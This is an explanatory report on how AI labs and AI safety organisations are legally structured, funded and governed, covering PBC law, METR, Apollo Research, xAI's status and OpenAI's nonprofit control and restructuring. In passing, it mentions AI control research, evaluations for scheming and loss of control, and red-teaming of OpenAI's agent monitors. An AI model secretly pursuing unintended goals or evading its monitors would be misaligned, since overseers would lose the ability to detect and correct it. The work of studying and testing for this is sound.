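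| | Delaware PBC | Certified B Corp | British community interest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A legal form | A private label | A legal form |
| Who checks the purpose? | The board, and shareholders with a large enough stake | B Lab | A public regulator |
| Does the status limit dividends? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the company become an ordinary one? | Yes, by amending its charter | It may be one already, and can give up the label | No, though it can become a charity |

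The promise is more credible under the British form because shareholders can't vote to take the assets for themselves, but investors also have far less reason to buy shares. A small group that tests AI models for a fee could probably work within these limits, but a frontier lab that needed tens of billions of dollars could not, unless donors or lenders supplied that much.

### Does the form add anything?

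Supporters think the law needs to protect directors who put a public benefit ahead of some profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022 as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. A PBC's directors could weigh the public's interests against the price. Craigslist's owners faced the complaint that a for-profit company must not openly put other aims above shareholders' returns, and a PBC's directors would have a better answer to it.

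A second argument is that the status shows customers, investors and job applicants what the company intends. The charter binds directors, if only loosely, whereas the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Google put in the documents for its 2004 share sale, was not legally binding. A reputation for taking its mission seriously could help a lab hire, which is part of the benefit *b* in the earlier formula.

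However, a signal works best when it would be hard for an insincere company to send, and PBC status is easy to get and to drop. Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a guide to becoming a PBC, defends the form in *A Strong First Step* (Dorff, 2026). But in a 2017 article that Dammann cites, Dorff called the statutes' means of holding companies to their purpose mostly "toothless".

Investors don't seem to be put off by the PBC form. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) studied 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital funds had put more than $2.5 billion into them, and the investors included top mainstream funds as well as specialists in social causes. Supporters can take this as proof that a company can have a mission and still raise money, but it may also be that investors didn't expect the mission to cost them anything.

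Critics say PBC law mostly repeats the freedom that the business judgment rule already gives directors. The PBC rules matter only when the interests of the public and the shareholders diverge, and then shareholders can use their votes to protect their own interests. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, whose work Dammann draws on, emphasise that a PBC can amend its charter to become an ordinary corporation, or give up its social aims in practice under investor pressure.

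The critics seem right about most basic safety research, which an ordinary board can already fund without much legal risk. The form should matter more for decisions that cost shareholders a lot, such as refusing a generous takeover bid or delaying a model for a year. Even then, it only permits directors to make these decisions. The same loose standard would protect a board that released the model on time and called the revenue essential to its mission.

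The form also does not address pressure from superstakeholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that rules of this kind respond to the ways shareholders apply pressure, such as lawsuits and board elections. Section 365 would not help a PBC whose researchers threatened to leave for a richer rival.

### What listed PBCs have done

Dammann looked for evidence of commitment in company charters. His sample was all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, apart from one shell company that had not yet bought a business. For each of the 17 with financial data, he found 20 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been public for the same number of years. He then compared the charters by hand.

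| Protection | PBCs that had it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| A larger majority needed to drop PBC status or change the benefit | 4 |
| Share classes with different voting rights | 9 |
| At least one of the two protections above | 11 |
| B Lab certification of the company or a subsidiary | 12 |
| Any of these protections | 16 |
| Charter terms that make it easier to sue over the mission | 0 |

The first row's count of four companies looks especially low because 13 of the other 15 required a larger majority to change some other part of their charters. Their lawyers evidently knew how to write such a clause but hadn't used it to protect the mission. The PBCs' charters also limited shareholder lawsuits about as much as ordinary companies' charters did.

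Dammann seems generous in taking the figure of 16 out of 19 as a sign that most of these companies aren't using the form just for show. Share classes with unequal votes keep founders in charge, which protects the mission only while the founders care about it. Many ordinary technology companies have such share classes too. Dammann found them more often among PBCs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Certification is weak evidence of what a company will do when pursuing its mission would cost it money.

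The PBCs had less debt than the matched companies and paid lower dividends relative to their assets. Both differences would make sense if PBCs were keeping money for social aims, though Dammann calls any explanation conjecture. The two groups had similar boards and similar environmental and social ratings.

He also found that companies had stronger protections when their law firms had handled more PBC listings. Most of the law firms had handled only one, so he expects charters to improve with experience and advises lawmakers to wait before tightening the rules. But founders who care more about their mission may look for more experienced lawyers. In that case, experience alone wouldn't improve the charters of companies whose founders care less.

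None of this shows whether PBCs sacrifice more profit for the public than other companies do. The closest evidence on AI is *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), which compares Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque concludes that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission. The effect of legal form is hard to separate from that of the market, because the study covers only three companies, all competing in the same expensive race. But the comparison gives no reason to think that PBC status alone makes a large difference.

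### Which AI companies are PBCs?

At least two frontier labs are PBCs as of December 2026. Anthropic, which is incorporated in Delaware, registered its shares for sale under its full legal name, "Anthropic, PBC". OpenAI's for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025, and a nonprofit still controls it. Both labs have added protections that the statute doesn't require, Anthropic through a special class of shares and OpenAI through special terms in its charter. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet.

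Elon Musk's xAI used to be on this list. *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's official business portal SilverFlume, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed in Nevada as a for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023. The Decoder later reported that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, whose stated aim was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada law required it to publish a report on its public impact every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

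In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still described xAI as a PBC. But LASST, a nonprofit that uses legal advocacy to make new technology safer, examined xAI's corporate filings and found that it had given up the status, despite what it had told the public and at least one court. The 2023 record can't confirm LASST's finding, because it covers only the company's first weeks and doesn't mention benefit status. The claim therefore rests on LASST's reading of later filings. LASST also campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so it isn't a neutral source, but its claim is specific enough that anyone with access to the filings could check it.

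The change attracted so little attention that a major business magazine could get xAI's status wrong. A law could fix this fairly easily by requiring companies to announce publicly when they drop public benefit status and explain why.

xAI has since become part of a larger company. SpaceX absorbed its parent, X.AI Holdings, on 2 February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026). The cover of SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the document for its own share sale, describes SpaceX simply as "a Texas corporation".

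## How are independent AI safety research organisations set up and paid?

Independent research groups rarely need billions of dollars for chips, so they can choose their legal form more freely than frontier labs can. Many of the best-known groups are nonprofits funded by donations. Others have sold shares to investors, and governments run a few. Whatever their form, they usually need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

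### Groups that live on donations

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. It started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation. Its tax filing for 2024, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and METR earned nothing from selling services. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, more than five times its 2024 revenue, though donors may pay that money over several years. Its website lists about two dozen technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team.

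METR says it chose this arrangement to stay independent. According to METR, its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, several large foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has never taken money from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free access to their models, and it refuses donations from frontier lab employees. This last rule is fairly new. In 2025, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR has $71 million in funding commitments, which makes it easier to turn these donations down.

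Barnes also explained that METR needs so much money because, to check a lab's arguments about safety, it has to hire people who could otherwise work at that lab. Nobody in the 2024 filing earned more than $275,000, even counting pay from related organisations. As an extreme comparison, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple with a package worth over $200 million.

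Redwood Research and FAR.AI are also nonprofits, both in Berkeley, California. Redwood is best known for work on AI control, or finding ways to use a model safely even if it tries to get around its restrictions. FAR.AI's founders wanted to do research that was too expensive for universities and not yet ready for companies to sell, which is close to the gap that Nelson and Arrow described.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations to build AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. He chose a nonprofit to protect the work from commercial pressure. If LawZero ever needs to train systems as large as the frontier labs' models, it will face the same shortage of capital that leads other nonprofits to consider selling shares.

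### Companies and a government institute

Goodfire is a PBC that sells interpretability tools. Before co-founding it, Eric Ho argued in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that safety start-ups could begin with customers' immediate problems and position themselves to tackle long-term risks later. He guessed that businesses would spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, so a frontier lab is both a part-owner and a possible customer.

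Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the investor-funded company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. He said it would release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The founders argued that this would shield their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. The company doesn't have to please customers now, but its investors are still paying for a share of a future product, which gives it little reason to publish what it learns.

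The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and taxpayers fund it. When the government set it up in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that AI companies should not be left to assess their own work. The institute doesn't need customers, so it can give its work away. For example, it released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Apollo Research adopted it in November 2024.

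The UK's AI Security Institute also pays for other people's research. It has supported METR and hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. The drawback is that ministers can change its priorities, as they did in February 2025, when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. The institute has also relied on developers to voluntarily let it test their models, so being part of the government hasn't solved the problem of access.

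### How Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It started in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations for a project and handles its administration. From the beginning, it told the public and its donors that it might become a company. Its early paid work included its contract with the UK institute and advising an AI lab on how to write about deceptive models.

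By the end of 2024, Apollo Research was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had hired five more full-time staff in six months. But it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

Apollo Research announced on 20 January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives two main reasons: demand for its research and testing was growing faster than a nonprofit could easily serve, and safety work needed to become much larger. The organisation also expected safety to be a big market and wanted to influence how that market developed.

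The new company first had to acquire the nonprofit's research methods and software. Giving them away would have let the company's shareholders profit from assets that donors had paid for, which the nondistribution constraint exists to prevent. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value them, and the company bought them at that price. This is a sensible safeguard, although nobody can know precisely what a method for detecting scheming will be worth. The nonprofit will spend its remaining money on its original mission, for instance by supporting research on scheming.

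The company then raised its first money from investors, led by the venture capital firm 50Y. More investors wanted to take part than it had room for. Apollo named the investors but not the amount raised. The money was for a product team, which has built Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and tries to stop dangerous actions. Donations still pay for some of the research and governance work. Apollo Research's 2026 job advert, *Expression Of Interest*, puts its London staff at about 35, and by May three more people worked in a new San Francisco office.

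Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported a shift from building tests for scheming to studying whether and how scheming will arise in future models. This is more basic research, whereas commercial drift might have been expected to make the work more applied. The shift is only mild evidence against such drift, because the investors had just arrived and donors were still sharing the cost.

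The effect on publication is harder to judge. Two months before the change, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) already stated that every new project started at the strictest level of secrecy and that staff had to justify sharing more. Apollo's reason was that some findings could help people build dangerous systems. Since the change, Apollo has said it intends to publish a lot of its research on monitoring. Whether it does will be a good test, because those results could also help Watcher's competitors.

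Apollo's rules on payment are also older than the company. It asks clients to pay a fair market price, never lets the fee depend on the result, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the developer. It doesn't take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. But these rules wouldn't obviously stop it from selling Watcher to a lab whose models it also tests. This could easily happen, because Apollo wants its first customers to be the companies that build and use the most advanced agents. If it published a critical report, Apollo might then lose a software contract as well as the next evaluation.

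To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him, and mission directors will still hold only a third of the seats if the board grows to six. Apollo did not explain in its announcement who can appoint or remove them. A lone mission director can object, and perhaps embarrass the company by resigning, but has much less power than mission directors would have with a majority of the board.

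Luthien, another safety organisation that is becoming a PBC, plans to protect its mission through a charter that allows a mission guardian to elect one director. It has postponed the appointment without setting a date. In the meantime, its founders hold shares with seven times the usual votes.

### Should safety researchers sell products?

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published his own defence of for-profit safety work, *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026), on the day of the announcement. He argues that companies should sell safety tools when the things customers pay for also reduce extreme risks. He thinks this depends mostly on whether lessons from today's products carry over. They might carry over to future models, if those are scaled-up versions of current ones, and from everyday problems to rarer and more serious ones. For example, access controls that stop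 a dishonest employee from stealing data could also restrict an AI model working against its owner.

If the lessons don't carry over, he accepts that building products is a distraction at best. Someone who thinks safety mainly needs a theoretical breakthrough should therefore reject his argument.

He also expects research to need far more computing power as AI systems do more of it. An organisation might be able to spend $10–100 million on automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. He thinks donors should pay for some of this, but guesses that venture capital funds usually decide faster.

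In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes (2026) put more emphasis on what a company learns from its customers. A research group can survive for years by convincing grantmakers and other researchers that its work is important, even if nobody uses it, but a start-up whose product nobody uses runs out of money. They add that nonprofits depend on a few donors, whereas a company that loses one investor can approach many others. The AI start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety funders give in a year.

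Revenue is useful feedback, but only about what the research is worth to potential buyers. A company that sold safety methods to developers could easily choose a method that was better for developers over one that was better for the public.

Hobbhahn calls the resulting danger "getting pulled sideways". A start-up might begin by selling safety tests to frontier labs, then find that the labs will pay more for tests of how capable their models are, or for simulated environments in which to train them. The company can plausibly excuse each step away from safety, for example by saying that the extra money will fund safety research. Hobbhahn admits that he worries about this kind of motivated reasoning in himself.

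Mawby and Landes reply that changing direction is often good, because the original idea may have been a bad one. That is sometimes true, but poor sales look much the same whether a safety idea is bad or merely unprofitable, so founders can't tell from the market which kind of idea they are giving up.

One commenter on their post objected that AI safety companies had a very bad record of keeping to their missions. The reply was that there were too few examples to show a pattern. According to the reply, Anthropic, the strongest example, had started as a safety company and was now speeding up frontier development, but had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Another commenter worried that better safety tools would let labs race faster while taking the same risk. This is possible, though labs have many other reasons to race.

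The two posts conflict over secrecy. Mawby and Landes argue that research hidden inside a company is better than research that never happens. They note that this assumes start-ups bring new people and money into the field instead of drawing them away from nonprofits. But Hobbhahn says that most of the people who understand the subject best already work at nonprofits or frontier labs. If he's right, a start-up that hires them from a nonprofit may turn research that everyone could have read into a trade secret. The new money helps only if it also pays to train new researchers or lets existing ones do much more.

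The authors have a stake in this, since Hobbhahn runs one of these companies, Mawby is starting another, and Landes works for BlueDot, which trains founders of safety start-ups. But Hobbhahn thinks theoretical work and most AI governance research should stay in nonprofits, and Mawby and Landes concede that businesses won't pay for everything that matters. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* is similarly optimistic about profit but expects the gravest dangers to need public investment. The dispute is therefore about work such as monitoring and interpretability tools, which some customers might buy.

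For those cases, Hobbhahn suggests that funders pay for a six-month trial before anyone chooses a legal form. If the idea could make money, the team would start a PBC and the funding would convert to shares. Otherwise, the team would start a nonprofit and the funding would be a donation. This would at least spare researchers from setting up a nonprofit and later having to buy their own work back from it. But if the funder made the decision, it would have a reason to favour shares, because it could sell them later.

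### Conflicts that no legal form removes

METR refuses payment for evaluations, while Apollo asks for the full market price. Both do this to protect their independence. A paid evaluator can promise that its fee doesn't depend on the result, but it still has to consider whether the client will hire it again. An unpaid evaluator avoids that problem, but its donors then subsidise safety tests for some of the richest companies in the world.

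Both kinds of evaluator also need access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

The terms of access can affect what the public learns. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them could veto the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But each company could withdraw without a public announcement until it approved the use of its private information, so readers wouldn't have known if a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad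 result.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about how much METR needed to stay on good terms with the AI companies involved. That need influenced the project's design and how hard METR resisted deletions. The companies could remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those comparisons would probably have been very useful to a regulator or a customer choosing between labs. METR stands by its conclusions, but being funded by donations did not free it from the need to keep developers happy.

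Evaluators have since obtained deeper access. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In November Apollo announced a pilot that places six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months, with public reports, according to a notice beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). Apollo argues that outsiders who see only the finished model will miss problems that arise earlier in its development. That seems right, but an evaluator who works inside a company for months may find it harder to criticise the people there.

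Reliance on one or two donors is a problem mainly for nonprofits, though a company with one big customer is in a similar position. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, received $8.5 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. A donor of that size would be hard to replace. METR has tried to avoid depending on so few donors, and says in *Why donate?* that support from a wide range of donors helps to keep its evaluations independent.

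An organisation can also use savings to cover a shortfall in income. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for over two decades, spent $6.5 million in 2024 and took in only $1.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. It had about $15 million left after debts, enough to cover the same gap for roughly three more years.

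### Pooled money and competition law

Combining money from several funders also limits any one funder's influence. Some of METR's donations come through pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, whose staff choose projects on behalf of many donors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs another pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, for independent research. That fund started in 2023 with a little over $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists, far less than METR raised in six months of 2026.

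A researcher who annoys one company is less likely to lose a grant if it comes from a pooled fund than if it comes from that company. But the companies share some interests, so researchers might still avoid conclusions that all of them would dislike, such as a case for strict regulation. Pooling also only partly solves the free-rider problem, because each company can still decide how much to contribute.

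Developers could do safety research together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Developers could also share computing power, incident reports or methods for making models safer. Lawyers worry about such projects because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade.

Felstead explains that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to a joint laboratory in which five developers each paid $2 million for a safety method. If the same five agreed to keep their prices up so that they could afford safety research, a court would probably condemn the agreement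 however good their intentions were.

The hardest case is an agreement to stop work on a dangerous model. Felstead considers four versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a safety test:

| How the pause works | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may see it as a limit on output |
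| Each developer separately promises a shared auditor to pause when told | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| The law requires a pause | None |

Under the plan, developers are also asked not to publish related research during a pause, so an arrangement that makes it easier to stop a company could make research harder to share.

It's unclear how much safety cooperation competition law prevents. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share some safety information, and nothing in Felstead's analysis suggests that ordinary joint research is illegal. But companies can't be sure in advance how a court will apply the rule of reason, and federal agencies, states and private businesses can all sue them. They also have less official guidance since 2024, when the federal competition agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between rivals.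 Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. A clear answer would help companies that want to cooperate, and would make it harder for others to use competition law as an excuse not to.

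## Did nonprofit control work at OpenAI?

A company controlled by a nonprofit can raise money from investors without giving them the power to overrule its mission. OpenAI is the best-known test of this idea, and the results so far are mixed. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 but had to take him back within five days. When OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, two state attorneys general pressed it to drop the plan. The nonprofit's safety committee has since delayed some model releases, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. It is unclear whether the committee knew about the failures that led to a serious accident in July 2026.

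### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Co-founder Elon Musk contributed $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in early 2018.

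By then the founders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and donors were unlikely to give that much. As a nonprofit, OpenAI couldn't sell shares to raise the money.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and staff could hold stakes. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit and included a warning that investors might never get a return. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

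### What the profit cap was worth

OpenAI also limited how much investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer later investors a lower multiple. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by the time OpenAI dropped the caps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. At the same 100x multiple, Microsoft could have received $1.3 trillion before the nonprofit got any of the excess. Its actual cap was probably lower, but OpenAI has not published the details. OpenAI also reportedly arranged for the caps to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years.

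A cap this high does little to reduce commercial pressure. In October 2025 Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times its investment. An investor that far below a cap of 100 times its investment wants more profit as much as an ordinary shareholder does. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became far more profitable than any company in history, which some of its founders thought AGI might make possible.

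The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit 26% of them. To compare the two arrangements, suppose Microsoft's $13 billion were the only capped investment, and let *T* be the total profit OpenAI ever pays out. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the nonprofit would receive whatever remained after the first $1.3 trillion. With ordinary shares, it would receive 0.26*T*.

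| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The arrangements are equal when *T* − 1.3 = 0.26*T*, or at about $1.76 trillion. Below that, the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares. Above it, the public loses by the change, and the loss grows with OpenAI's success. (The real sums are more complicated, because there were other investors with their own caps and the nonprofit also had a small ordinary stake.)

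The nonprofit also received a warrant, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes as a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this target gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

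Some critics think the nonprofit should have received much more. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair price would have left the nonprofit with over half of the company. What counts as a fair share depends mostly on how likely one thinks the enormous profits in the bottom rows of the table are.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

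The board had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. No court reversed the dismissal. This part of the design worked, because the directors could dismiss a popular and successful chief executive without worrying, as an ordinary company's board would, that angry shareholders would vote them out.

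But the board could not make anyone work for a new chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many of the signatories probably admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. They also had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such employees "superstakeholders".

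Microsoft made the threat much more credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there, and the company offered to hire their colleagues too. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use much of its technology. The offer meant that hundreds of people could move together and carry on with similar work, instead of having to look for jobs separately.

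The board could still have refused. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Legally, she may well have been right, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to investors. But a collapse would have helped the mission only if it slowed dangerous work or moved it somewhere safer. More likely, the same researchers would have built the same kind of models at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it.

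Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The nonprofit kept all its legal powers through the crisis, but future directors now knew what might happen if they used them.

### Why did the board dismiss Altman?

In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Without a fuller explanation, many people assumed there had been a dispute about safety.

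In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor, by then the chair, disputed her account of the role of safety, citing an outside review that the law firm WilmerHale had carried out for the new board. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

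Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

When the case came to trial in 2026, jurors heard more testimony about the dismissal, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). But they decided the case on the time limit for filing claims, so no court has ruled on which account is right.

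The accounts conflict less than they may seem. A board that can't trust what managers tell it can't oversee safety, even if no particular model is in dispute. If Toner is right, the board had a good reason to act. Even so, it was poorly placed to win over the staff because it gave them almost no evidence for its decision.

### The attorneys general keep the nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a PBC and leave the nonprofit with a minority stake. The nonprofit would have spent its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted to give investors ordinary shares. It later argued that capping profits had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many companies competing, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* recounts.

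OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to study the restructuring plan. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. When OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

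Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures shows how much the two officials changed, and how much the nonprofit still lost:

| | 2019–2025 | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | In safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The company's management | Nothing, beyond a minority shareholder's vote | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
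| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, based on press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |

The main terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation holds all of OpenAI's Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic's Class N shares, which have almost no votes, are unrelated.) The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create other shares that can vote for directors.

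The Foundation has 26% of the cash-flow rights and a much larger, though not total, part of the control rights. Fortune (2026) described the nonprofit as giving up 74% of its control, but that figure refers to the shares that other people own. Other shareholders can't appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months.

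That vote would be hard to win against the Foundation's wishes. On the October 2025 figures, and assuming one vote per share, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and would need 66.7%, so about 90% of their shares would have to support the removal. Microsoft holds 27%, so it could block the removal by not voting for it.

The most unusual term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. This is much stricter than an ordinary PBC's duty to balance shareholders' interests against other interests. If delaying a dangerous model would cost shareholders $10 billion, OpenAI's board may not weigh that loss against the danger, although an ordinary PBC's board could.

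The rule has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so its board might treat a choice about how fast to train a model as commercial. A director could also sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly is the best way to benefit humanity, and so support the release on the basis of the mission.

There is also some confusion about what the mission is. Fortune reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax filing, and the critical scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* counts this against OpenAI. But the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which did not change. Removing safety from the tax filing was a bad sign about OpenAI's priorities, but it probably did not change the directors' legal duties.

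These terms mostly concern whether anyone can stop the company, and have much less effect on whether safety research gets done or shared. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, staff and models without charge, but on terms that preserve the value of the intellectual property. It must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. It doesn't have to spend any minimum amount on safety research or publish the results.

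### Who decides whether to release a model?

OpenAI's managers ordinarily decide whether to release a model. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for dealing with dangerous abilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision.

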